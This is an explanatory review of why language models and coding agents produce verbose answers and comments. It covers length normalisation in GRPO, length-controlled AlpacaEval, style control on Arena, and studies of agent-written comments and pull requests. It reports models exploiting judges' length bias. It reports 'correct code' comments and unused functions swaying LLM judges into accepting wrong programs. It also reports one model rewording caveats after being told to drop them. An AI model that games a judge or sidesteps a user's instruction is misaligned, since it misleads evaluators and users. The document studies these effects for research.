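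To test the effect on training, Liu and colleagues made Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by length or by the standard deviation. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small pretrained model, on competition math questions with each method, rewarding only correct final answers. Answers grew longer under both methods as rewards rose. Under GRPO they kept growing even as rewards improved more slowly, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On five math benchmarks, Dr. GRPO produced substantially shorter wrong answers with no loss of reasoning performance. In a second comparison, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra math pretraining, accuracy and length rose together under GRPO, and Dr. GRPO again reduced the growth in length.

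The experiment supports their explanation, but Dr. GRPO removes two divisions at once, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of dividing by length. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) changes the normalisations one at a time, in a model with about a billion parameters. The choice hardly affected accuracy after 80 training steps: Dr. GRPO scored 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, against 52.6% for the standard method. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that accuracy doesn't suffer, but these accuracy results don't show which of the two divisions affects length.

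Some implementations of proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that developers commonly use for RLHF, have the same problem as GRPO. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations and found that all of them divided by answer length, although PPO's objective contains no such division. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same fixed length and the division is harmless. RLHF runs that used this code may have had the same bias in addition to any bias in the reward model.

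### How much the division matters

Other measurements suggest that the effect varies a lot. *R²PO* (2026) compares an early and a late stage of GRPO training on 100 grade-school math problems. Wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens on average, while correct ones stayed at 212. This fits the explanation, but the growth is only 5%, and the averages must be based on few wrong answers.

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, found a much larger length gap between wrong and correct answers when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO's division by length. Training was also unstable, whereas it was stable for a model that had already learned to write long reasoning. They attribute the difference to how much the lengths varied within a group. Dividing by length changes little when the answers in a group have similar lengths. Early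 in training, the standard deviation of length among answers to one prompt was 1.10 times the mean for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 0.45 times for the other model.

The same division can also shorten outputs. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a vision model that lists the objects in an image. Early in training, its short lists were more likely to do well, so the division pushed it to list fewer objects. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the length bias isn't very significant in GRPO, because the contributions from correct and wrong answers generally balance, but is stronger in a related algorithm, GSPO.

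These results are compatible. If answers of every length are equally likely to be correct, the positive weights on correct answers and the negative weights on wrong ones cancel on average at each length, so dividing by length has no overall effect. If long answers are wrong more often, their weights are negative on average, and dividing by length makes them smaller without changing their sign. The division therefore weakens the penalty on long wrong answers and gives short answers more influence. Whether outputs then grow or shrink depends on how often the short answers are correct.

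Removing the division also has drawbacks. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) also attributes the bias to GRPO's averaging rather than to verifiable rewards, but notes that Dr. GRPO's updates are noisier. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Balanced Aggregation* that if every token has equal weight, one wrong answer of 1,000 tokens has ten times the total influence of one correct answer of 100 tokens. When wrong answers are longer, training then consists mostly of suppressing them.

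Huang and colleagues compared the two rules on two models and two sets of math problems, using average accuracy on six math and coding benchmarks. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, weighting every token equally gave higher peak accuracy, by 0.2 and 1.3 points. On Qwen3-1.7B, averaging within each answer gave higher accuracy at the end of training, by 1.2 and 2.7 points. Neither rule was best throughout, and these results compare accuracy, not the length of the trained models' answers.

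The choice may matter more for agents. *EviRover* (2026), which trains an agent for visual perception, points out that repeated inspections and unsuccessful attempts lengthen a run. If every token has equal weight, the longest runs dominate the update, so the paper favours averaging within each run. The same argument should apply to a coding agent that rereads files and reruns tests, but averaging within each run also brings back the weaker per-token penalty on long failures.

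### Useful reasoning and overthinking

Some of the growth in output length under RLVR is useful, because a model can solve harder problems if it works through more steps. To find where the benefit stops, Nohara and colleagues trained versions of the same model with length penalties of different strengths, then compared accuracy with average output length.

On AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems, the best length-penalised version of Qwen3-4B-Base got 24.7% right with about 6,600 tokens per answer. The version without a penalty got 19.5% right with over 12,000 tokens. On the harder AIME 2025 problems, the same model's accuracy rose with length across the whole range tested, from 13.3% to 21.5%. The best length therefore depends on the difficulty of the task. In tests with a smaller model, accuracy also peaked at a middle length on two code-generation benchmarks.

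The output limit didn't explain the decline. Nohara and colleagues raised it from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens and repeated the tests on the smaller model, and the pattern remained. They found that longer outputs made the model's most common answer to a problem correct more often, but individual attempts differed from that answer more often. Longer reasoning can therefore help someone who samples many answers and takes the most common one, while giving less reliable results to a developer who asks a coding assistant once and usually gets a single attempt.

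Researchers had noticed excessive reasoning earlier. *Beyond Passing Tests* quotes Chen and colleagues' description of "overthinking", in which a model spends a lot of computation on a simple problem, such as the 2 + 3 in their paper's title, for little benefit. Nohara and colleagues also cite two 2025 studies of already trained models. One found that making a model reason for longer could lower its accuracy, and the other found that both very short and very long attempts at the same question were less likely to be correct.

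Self-checking phrases such as "wait" or "let's try again" aren't enough to show that the extra reasoning helps. Liu and colleagues found them in the output of DeepSeek-V3-Base, which DeepSeek later trained with reinforcement learning to make R1-Zero. R1-Zero used them more often, but that didn't necessarily mean higher accuracy.

Long reasoning is also different from a long visible answer. In the math experiments, the length includes all the working, while the result being checked can be a single number. If a product hides the reasoning, longer reasoning could make a coding assistant slower and more expensive without lengthening what the developer reads. Preference training bases its reward on what the judge sees, so it is a more likely source of closing summaries and repeated explanations.

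GRPO's division by length would, if anything, discourage a long summary after a successful fix. If the short and long versions of the pagination fix both pass and another answer in the group fails, each token of the short version gets more reinforcement than each token of the long one. A habit of long reasoning might still carry over into longer code or more comments, but *Beyond Passing Tests* reports that no known study has directly measured whether verbose reasoning leads to verbose code.

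## How judges and leaderboards treat long answers

Developers usually train several versions of a model, with different data or settings, and choose between them. They often choose by win rate, the share of comparisons in which people or an LLM judge (a language model that grades or compares outputs) prefer a model's answer to a rival's. This works like best-of-n sampling, but selects among whole models instead of single answers. If the versions are about equally good and the judges lean towards long answers, the most verbose version will tend to win, even if the reward model had no length bias.

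LLM judges can also affect training directly, since developers use them to label preference data, as in the UltraFeedback dataset. LMArena, which runs a large public leaderboard, wrote in 2024 that most language models are optimised with an LLM judge or a reward model that approximates human preference.

LMArena's leaderboard, originally called Chatbot Arena and now Arena, ranks models by the votes of people who compare two anonymous answers to their own prompt. A high rank is good publicity, so developers have a reason to aim for votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes undisclosed private testing on the site and selective reporting of scores. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 Maverick was customised for human preference. Neither source shows that developers selected for length, but length was one way to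 gain votes.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) gives the clearest measure of how much people prefer longer answers. Scale AI runs a chat application that occasionally shows users two answers in the middle of a conversation and asks which they prefer. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Users could also call a tie. These are raw win rates, so some of the longer answers presumably won because they were better. The 2,000-token gap is also much larger than the gap of about 200 tokens between the two versions of the pagination fix.

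### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark that gives 805 instructions to the model under test and to a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo in the 2024 version. GPT-4 Turbo also acts as the judge. For each instruction, it gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the average probability is the win rate. The benchmark's creators randomised the order of the two answers but didn't correct for length, because people had shown similar biases in the data the creators analysed. But once AlpacaEval became a leaderboard, systems could exploit the judge's biases in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people.

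Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, proposed a correction. It estimates what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They start by fitting a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. With a fixed baseline, it has this form:

P(judge prefers the model) = sigmoid(θ + φ × tanh(d/s) + ψ × γ)

The first term, θ, is the model's general strength relative to the baseline. In the second term, d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ measures how strongly length is linked to winning for this model. The tanh function keeps its output between −1 and 1, so each further increase in length matters less. In the third term, γ is how hard the instruction is for the baseline, and ψ is how much that difficulty affects the comparison with this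 model.

Dubois and colleagues estimate γ once, using all the models on the leaderboard, and then fit the other three numbers separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the existing scores. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all 805 instructions.

Suppose that θ and ψ are zero, so the model is as good as the baseline, and φ is 0.8. If an answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.8 × tanh(1), or 0.61, and the judge has a 65% chance of preferring it. At two standard deviations, the chance is 68%. Without the length term, the chance is 50% in both cases.

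To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues ran the same models with their normal prompt, with a request to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information, and with a request for as much detail as possible. These are some of the win rates, in percent:

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: corrected | Normal: raw | Normal: corrected | Detailed: raw | Detailed: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
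| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |

Before the correction, telling GPT-4 Turbo to be concise rather than detailed could change its score by more than 41 points. Afterwards, the range was just under 10 points. For Mixtral, the difference almost disappeared. For the other three models in the table, concise answers still scored 7 to 9 points below normal ones. The scores alone are not enough to tell whether this is because the correction left some of the bias in place or because the models left out something useful when they tried to be brief.

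The correction also changed the ranking. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. A Mistral model that combined DPO with best-of-16 sampling, and whose answers were 28% longer than the baseline's, fell eight places. Open models trained with RLHF generally fell the most, which Dubois and colleagues consider consistent with such models having exploited the judge's bias.

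A correction for length can itself be exploited. Dubois and colleagues took GPT-4's answers and cut nearly all of them to a few characters, sparing only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. Because the losses were now mostly short answers, an ordinary regression attributed them to length and predicted a high win rate at equal length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected rate was 25.9%. A mild penalty on large values of the length coefficient reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

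Length control also does not remove a judge's other preferences. Arena reported in September 2026 that LLM judges choose their own responses 70% more often than people choose them. A developer who uses a verbose model to judge its successors might therefore preserve that model's style even after correcting for length.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

In August 2024, the group that then ran Chatbot Arena applied a similar correction to human votes. As LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains, the leaderboard already used the Bradley–Terry model to give every AI model a strength score. The new version added terms for the length of the answers and for their headings, bold text and lists:

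P(A beats B) = sigmoid(strength of A − strength of B + c × length difference + formatting terms)

LMSYS calculates the length difference as (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), then rescales it so that the coefficients can be compared. Dividing by the combined length makes the same gap in tokens count for less when the answers are long. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 before rescaling, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. Unlike AlpacaEval, LMSYS uses one value of c for all models.

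The fitted coefficient was 0.249 for length and between 0.019 and 0.031 for the three kinds of formatting. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because longer answers contain more lists. Length was therefore the strongest style feature by this measure, but formatting still had a large effect on some models' ranks:

| Model | Original rank | Controlling for length | Controlling for formatting | Controlling for both |
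|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

The small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini ranked level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell well below it once the ranking controlled for style. A developer choosing a model from the original ranking could have mistaken style for ability.

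Newer models show the same pattern. In Scale AI's 2025 data, controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. Scale AI also corrects for loading time, because users tended to prefer the slower answer. The company suggests they may have taken the wait as a sign of more careful thought.

Arena has since changed its method. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji count and emotional tone to the style features. The style-controlled text ranking was still in use in 2026, when the user andreferretti reported in *Text style control is out of sync* that a recent model was missing from the published data, and a maintainer added it. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May 2026 the site began correcting for two biases in votes collected during ordinary chats, one towards the answer on the left and the other towards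 models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies.

In August 2025, Arena made the plain Bradley–Terry ranking, without style control, the default for its search leaderboard because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. Style corrections that suit chat may also be wrong for coding assistants, since most of the votes behind these methods come from general conversation.

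### When the extra length is useful

The main objection to these corrections is that useful content makes answers longer. Suppose that when a code change requires converting existing data, one assistant always explains how and another never does. The first will write longer answers and deserve to win more often. A regression may attribute some of those wins to length, and the correction would then lower the assistant's score for an explanation its users needed.

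LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational and that length may go together with quality in ways the regression doesn't capture. It gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and better. Fitting the length coefficient φ separately for each model, as AlpacaEval does, doesn't solve this. If a model writes more on the instructions where it has more to contribute, φ will still include some of the effect of its better content.

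A length-corrected score compares assistants as if their answers were equally long, which is narrower than measuring which one is more useful. Dubois and colleagues describe comparison at equal length as a simplifying assumption. Publishing the raw score as well lets readers see both results. If a model's lead disappears after the correction, someone still has to read the answers to find out whether the extra text was useful.

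Dubois and colleagues also found that, across 38 models, their correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, although the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). If the correction had mostly removed credit for useful content, agreement with human votes should have fallen. But Chatbot Arena's voters also favoured length, and its rankings did not yet control for style. The higher correlation therefore suggests that GPT-4 Turbo favoured length more than people did, but it doesn't show that the corrected score measures quality alone.

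*Style Outweighs Substance* casts more basic doubt on relying on judges at all. It found no correlation between LLM judges' preferences and more concrete measures of whether a model behaves as intended. Lamparth and colleagues prove that when a developer edits a reward model to remove a bias, no score computed on a fixed distribution of test answers, including a win rate, can distinguish a successful edit from one that went too far. This holds even if the developer knows the true quality of every test answer. To tell the two apart, the developer has to examine what the model writes after training with the edited reward.

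As with reward models, an experiment that changes only the length or appearance of an answer avoids much of this difficulty. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of this kind. Such trials are easier to run on code than on prose, because researchers can lengthen a program without changing its behaviour.

### Altering code without changing what it does

*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether LLM judges could ignore changes that don't affect whether code is correct. The researchers collected 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect human-written solution to each problem, and removed all comments. Six judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read each problem and a solution and decided whether the solution was correct, without a reference solution or test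 suite. The researchers then changed the comments, renamed variables or added unused functions, and had the judges evaluate the solutions again.

Putting the comment "correct code" at the top of a program was the most effective way to get a judge to accept it. In Python, the comment raised GPT-4o's acceptance of correct programs from 84.7% to 92.2% and of incorrect programs from 36.9% to 49.0%. It raised Llama 3.1 70B's acceptance of incorrect Python programs from 16.5% to 41.9%. The closing summary in the long version of the pagination fix contains a similar claim, that the function "now returns the correct number of pages", but Moon and colleagues tested comments inside the code, not chat messages.

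More comments did not always help. When the added comments described the wrong task, GPT-4o accepted 59.8% of correct Java programs, down from 86.5%. The judges were responding to the content of the comments as well as to the extra text.

The test closest to surplus code added functions that the program never called. With one such function, the results had no consistent direction across judges. GPT-4o accepted fewer correct Python programs (77.7%, down from 84.7%), while Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted slightly more. Moon and colleagues then gave Gemini up to eight unused functions in Python:

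| Unused functions | Average length of correct programs | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 327 | 79.7% | 36.5% |
| 1 | 558 | 81.6% | 43.2% |
| 2 | 579 | 82.8% | 39.7% |
| 4 | 981 | 85.0% | 50.3% |
| 6 | 1,463 | 88.2% | 55.1% |
| 8 | 1,938 | 89.3% | 53.4% |

Padding mainly made Gemini more lenient. Half of the programs were correct, and the share it accepted rose from 58% to 71% when they were padded. Its overall accuracy fell less, from 71.6% to 68.0%. If a developer used a judge like this to select training data, it would accept padded wrong programs more often than plain wrong ones.

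But length may not be the cause. Moon and colleagues note that unused functions make a program look more complex as well as longer, and their experiment can't separate the two effects. Renaming variables to random letters gave a similar result. Gemini was stricter than usual with one-letter names but more lenient with names of two letters or more, and increasingly so up to 48 letters. Long random names lengthen the code but also make it harder to read, so the judge may have had more trouble spotting errors or treated obscure code as sophisticated.

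Asking Gemini to write test cases before its verdict helped only a little. The average shift across the six kinds of change fell from 8.4 to 4.1 points for incorrect programs and from 5.2 to 4.2 for correct ones, but Gemini's accuracy on unaltered programs fell from 71.6% to 66.8%. Running a good test suite would be more reliable because an unused function can't affect the result but, as with RLVR, adding one would not lower the score.

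These judges date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be harder to mislead. They were also asked whether a single program was correct, while a developer comparing coding assistants often wants to know which of two working programs is better. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of LLM judges for software engineering, includes a test better suited to that question, in which both candidates have identical code but only one comes with a long self-justifying note. If the candidate with the note appears first in half the trials, any consistent preference must come from the note.

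Human votes on coding answers are harder to interpret. Coding made up only 12.4% of the prompts in Scale AI's data, so its overall figures mostly reflect other kinds of questions. Arena has a separate leaderboard for web development, where models build pages and whole applications. If voters mostly look at the finished application, their votes may not reflect redundant comments or helper functions in the code. In June 2026 Arena added a leaderboard for agents that uses signals from real sessions, such as file downloads, retries and signs of disapproval. Those signals should depend less on which answer looks more thorough, but a user may download a working file without noticing that it is twice as long as necessary.

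### Rating verbosity directly

Win rates reveal a preference for length only indirectly. A judge could instead rate the length of each answer on a scale from too terse to too verbose. Here is an invented scale for the message that accompanies the pagination fix:

| Rating | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | Far too terse | No message |
| −1 | Slightly too terse | "Fixed the page count." |
| 0 | About right | One sentence that gives the cause of the bug |
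| +1 | Slightly too verbose | The same sentence and a list of the edits |
| +2 | Far too verbose | The 85-word closing summary |

A scale like this penalises missing information as well as padding, whereas YapBench counts only the excess over a minimal answer. The results should include the share of answers at each rating, because an assistant that alternates between −2 and +2 averages 0 but never gives an answer of the right length. Correctness needs a separate score, because a judge may otherwise mark an answer as too terse when it is actually wrong.

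The leaderboards and code tests described above do not use such a scale, so they provide no figure for how well it would agree with human ratings. Measuring agreement would take some care. Suppose people rate 80 of 100 answers as too verbose. A judge that gives every answer that label agrees with them 80% of the time but has learned nothing about the individual answers. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

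kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here the observed and expected agreement are both 0.8, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. Weighted kappa suits a five-point scale better because it penalizes confusing −2 with +2 more than confusing 0 with +1.

The human raters would also need to know whether the answer is for a novice or an experienced programmer. Even a judge that agrees well with them could share their bias towards length. A developer could check for this by taking answers that people had rated 0 and adding comments that only restate the code. The judge's ratings should then move towards +2.

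## Comments, progress notes and summaries written by coding agents

A preference for length doesn't determine what kind of text a coding agent will add. Much of what agents add is narration, text in which an agent describes its reasoning or progress. Here is another invented version of the pagination fix, with correct code and three unnecessary comments:

```python
# Import the math module
import math

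def page_count(items, per_page):
    # Now uses math.ceil instead of floor division
    # Wait, per_page could be 0. The caller checks for that, so this is fine.
    return math.ceil(len(items) / per_page)
```

The comment about the import restates the line below it. The comment about `math.ceil` describes a change that a reviewer can already see in the diff, and someone who opens the file next year will find no floor division to compare it with. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* calls these "temporal comments" and counts them as excess because they describe what changed instead of why. The comment that starts with "Wait" is part of the agent's reasoning. Its one useful fact could be written in half the space as `# The caller ensures per_page > 0`.

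Messages to the developer, such as the progress notes and closing summary in the long version of the fix, have the same problem. A summary that said "I couldn't run the invoice tests because they need a database password" would be more useful than a list of edits, because the developer can't learn that from the diff.

Svihla (2026), in *Using Opus 5 Without Going Insane*, gives examples from several weeks of daily work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. He asked why some tests ran only on Unix and got an answer of about 130 words. The last paragraph added that the model hadn't made that design decision and that its change had only adjusted two test helpers. When he replied "simplify", the model gave the main explanation in 28 words. He also reports that every response used to end with a paragraph starting "One thing worth noting", and that when he told the model not to add caveats, it reworded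 them. This is one developer's account of one model, so it can't show how common the habit is.

### How many comments models add

In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 people, mostly computer science students, 35 minutes to solve as many short Python tasks as they could. Some had autocomplete from a language model, some had a chat window, and a control group had no model. Participants with autocomplete added an average of 0.85 comments to the code they started with, compared with 0.59 for those with chat and 0.41 for those with no model.

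The difference between autocomplete and no model is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.000003), but the models may not have written all the extra comments. Mozannar and colleagues point out that programmers often type a comment to tell an autocomplete model what they want next. Chat users type their requests in a separate window, which may be why they added fewer comments. The margins of error for chat and no model, 0.08 and 0.13, overlap, so the experiment is only weak evidence that chat adds comments.

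In *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?*, Dou, Jia and colleagues (2024) had seven models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, solve about 1,000 Python problems. Solutions that failed the tests generally contained more comments than solutions that passed, and the number of comments varied more among the failed solutions.

Problem difficulty alone could explain much of this link between comments and errors, because Dou and colleagues counted comments without dividing by program length. Harder problems produce more failures and also need longer programs, which have more places for comments. In APPS+, one of the three problem sets, GPT-4 solved 72% of the introductory problems, whose reference solutions averaged 10 lines, but only 36% of the competition problems, whose reference solutions averaged 34. Comparing correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem would remove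 most of the effect of difficulty.

Both studies used short exercises. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined real projects by searching GitHub for comments that credit a language model, such as "by ChatGPT". It matched 7,471 files that a model had probably written with files of similar size that people had written for the same projects before each project's first known use of AI. Comments made up a larger share of the AI-written files, although the number of comment lines per file did not differ significantly.

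The search method probably exaggerates the difference, because it can only find AI-written files that have at least one comment. In a 20-line file, the line crediting ChatGPT is 5% of the total. Most of the credits were for general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, so much of this code may have come from a chat window rather than a coding agent.

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, looked at coding agents directly. The data came mainly from AIDev, a collection of pull requests that agents opened on GitHub, and covered December 2024 to July 2025. Kraishan counted comment lines in the code that 8,933 pull requests added in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript:

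| Author | Median lines changed, all pull requests | Median share of added lines that were comments |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 495 | 7.6% |
| GitHub Copilot | 76 | 6.5% |
| Cursor | 96 | 4.2% |
| OpenAI Codex | 63 | 0% |
| Devin | 61 | 0% |
| Humans | 52 | 0% |

A median of 0% means at least half of the pull requests added no comment lines. A larger change is more likely to contain at least one comment, which could explain some of Claude Code's lead. But Copilot's pull requests were only slightly larger than Codex's, so size probably doesn't explain the gap between those two. People may also have used the products for different kinds of work. Still, the medians for Codex and Devin suggest that an agent doesn't have to comment heavily.

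These products have since moved to newer models. In August 2026, the Ruby on Rails web framework project published a comparison of several current models (Ruby on Rails, 2026). Claude Opus 5 commented most heavily in application code. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote no comments there but wrote 112 comment lines in tests. Comments in application code and tests are worth counting separately because a single total would hide this difference.

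*Verbosity Measurement*, from Sonar, a company that makes code-analysis tools, defines comment density as comment lines divided by total lines of code. If an agent writes twice as much code and twice as many comments as necessary, its comment density stays the same. The same page lists a separate judgement of whether comments add context or merely restate the code. None of the counts above makes that distinction, so they don't measure how many of the comments are unwanted.

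### Pull request descriptions

Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, compared the descriptions of 33,596 pull requests from the five agents in AIDev. They measured length and formatting, and counted polite phrases such as "let me know", which also appears at the end of the invented summary in the long pagination fix. They then looked at how reviewers responded:

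| Agent | Description style | Reviewers' comments | Merged | Median time until merged or closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | Many headers and lists | Little engagement | 82.6% | 0.02 hours |
| Cursor | Mostly plain text, polite | Largest share negative | 65.2% | 0.90 hours |
| Claude Code | Long, with emojis | Longest, largest share positive | 59.0% | 1.95 hours |
| Devin | Few headers or lists | Little engagement | 53.8% | 8.91 hours |
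| GitHub Copilot | Long, with many code blocks | Most per pull request | 43.0% | 13.0 hours |

The merge rates depend partly on how people use each product, so they don't necessarily show that reviewers like Codex's structured descriptions and dislike Copilot's long ones. A time of 0.02 hours is just over a minute, which is hardly enough to read a description and check the code. Many of the people who merged Codex's work had probably looked at it before the pull request existed, or didn't review it closely. Kraishan found review records for only 5.4% of Codex's pull requests, compared with 51.2% of Copilot's.

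Claude Code's pull requests waited longest for a first human review, with a median of 12.6 hours against one to four hours for the other agents. Kraishan thinks a plausible reason is that they were much larger. Watanabe and colleagues also warn that structured descriptions may be linked to faster reviews because they accompany simpler changes or better code. A researcher could measure the effect of the description itself by randomly assigning a short or a long description to the same change and comparing the reviews.

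Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, compared the same 33,596 agent pull requests with 6,618 human ones, judging the text on samples of about 600 from each group. They scored each commit message by how similar it was in meaning to one a model wrote from the diff. The median was 0.72 for agents and 0.68 for humans. They scored each pull request description by its similarity to the commit messages, and humans did slightly better, at 0.88 against 0.86. They conclude that agents describe individual commits well but are worse at summarizing the whole change.

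Neither measure penalizes repetition. A message that restates the diff should score well, while one that explains why the change was necessary may score lower, because the diff often doesn't contain the reason. A pull request description can also get a high score by repeating the commit messages. Pham and Ghaleb found that high-scoring agent descriptions tended to have at least 80 words, but that may only be because longer descriptions repeat more of the commits.

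GitHub keeps comments and descriptions but not the messages an agent writes between tool calls, so researchers can't count those progress notes by studying pull requests. They would need recordings of whole sessions.

### Where the comments might come from

Several causes could be at work together, and each would call for a different remedy.

Models may have learned to over-comment in pretraining from tutorials, which explain lines that an experienced programmer would leave without a comment. Dou and colleagues explain their result in a similar way, suggesting that code for complex problems has more comments in the training data. Mozannar and colleagues' experiment offers some support for a pretraining origin. Two of the three autocomplete models were base versions of CodeLlama, without the training that turns a model into a chat assistant, yet the autocomplete groups added the most comments.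 However, every autocomplete prompt started with a comment telling the model to write only Python, which may have encouraged more comments.

A researcher could test this explanation by pretraining two copies of a small model on the same programs, with the comments removed for one copy, and then giving both the same later training. If both then commented equally often, the later training would be the more likely source. Tutorials seem a poor explanation for comments such as "Now uses math.ceil instead of floor division", since finished example code rarely has an earlier version to mention.

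Preference training could also encourage comments if raters like explained code. Participants in Figl and colleagues' study, including the experienced programmers, rated commented snippets as more helpful. But people in the middle of a task may want less explanation. When Mozannar and colleagues asked their participants how the chat assistants could improve, one wanted them to "get rid of all explanations and stick to code only" unless the user asked for more.

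A researcher could isolate the raters' influence by showing one group the answers with comments and another group the same answers with the comments hidden. The researcher would then train one model on each group's labels, using the original answers, comments included, for both. If the model trained on labels from raters who saw the comments wrote more of them, the raters' preference would be the cause.

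A comment may also help the model write the code that follows. Once the model has written "Round up so that a partly full last page counts", a correct return statement probably becomes more likely. If so, RLVR could increase commenting even though test suites ignore comments. Solutions with a helpful comment would pass more often, so training would reinforce the comment along with the code.

Dou and colleagues cite earlier research in which comments improved models' performance on code. They also suggest that models may write more comments when they are unsure of a solution. Their finding that failed solutions have more comments doesn't rule out a benefit, because comments may help on hard problems, but not enough for the model to solve them.

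Researchers could test this explanation without training a large model. They could block comments while the model writes, and compare the pass rate with that of code whose comments were deleted afterwards. If the model needs comments to work out the solution, blocking them should lower the pass rate most when hidden reasoning is turned off. Blocking might also lower the pass rate because the model isn't used to writing uncommented code, so the test should include a version of the model fine-tuned on such code.

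Comments might also serve as notes for later sessions, since an agent starting a new session may have no record of the last one but can still read the comments in the file. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026) tested a similar idea on the files where developers keep standing instructions for coding agents. The researchers reconstructed comments explaining the reasoning behind the instructions, then had an agent remove instructions that were no longer needed. With the comments, the agent left an average of 92 instructions, and the resulting files satisfied 44.2% of the constraints tested. Without them, it left an average of 105, and the files satisfied 37.6%.

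Writing down reasons can evidently help a later agent, at least in instruction files. But a model would learn to write such notes only if its training rewarded them. To test whether agents learn this, a researcher could train them on tasks that last several sessions and delete their comments between sessions in half of the runs. If the agents learn to leave notes for themselves, commenting should increase more in the runs where the comments are kept.

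Agents may also copy the style of the codebase they are working in. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (2026) examined log messages, which programs write to record their activity. In a typical repository, agents' messages were about as long as those of human programmers, although in one repository the median agent message was more than twice as long. If the same were true of comments, agents would comment about as much as the human programmers in the same repository. The human pull requests in Kraishan's sample all came from repositories where agents had also worked, and most added no comments, so copying probably doesn't explain all of the comments from Claude Code and Copilot.

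Copying could still make an agent's existing habit worse. Suppose that the share of comment lines in an agent's new code is

new share = a + b × existing share

The share of comments in an agent's new code can be modelled as a + bs, where s is the share already in the codebase, a is the share the agent would write if there were no comments, and b is how strongly it copies what is there. If a is 4% and b is 0.5, the agent writes 5% comments in a codebase that has 2%. This raises the existing share, so the next change has slightly more. The share levels off at a / (1 − b), or 8%, where new and existing code have the same proportion of comments. If b were 0.8, it would keep growing to 20%, and the agent would by then be copying a style that agents had mostly created.

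A researcher could measure a and b fairly easily by giving an agent the same tasks in three copies of a codebase, one unchanged, one without comments and one with extra comments. The copy without comments would give a, and the differences between the copies would give b. The results would also show whether deleting old comments is enough to reduce new ones.

### Long reasoning and long code

Comments that read like leftover reasoning raise the question of whether models that reason at length also write longer code. According to *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review of 628 studies, no known study had measured this directly as of October 2026. The review mentions work by Xue and colleagues on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, in which models often still succeeded with modestly fewer reasoning steps. This suggests that some of the reasoning was unnecessary, but success rates don't measure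 code length.

Longer reasoning could make a model's code longer or shorter. A model that works through many special cases might write code for all of them, or repeat uncertainties from its reasoning in comments. It might also write shorter code because it has already found a simple solution. Comparing reasoning length with code length across different tasks wouldn't show which happens, since hard tasks tend to need more of both.

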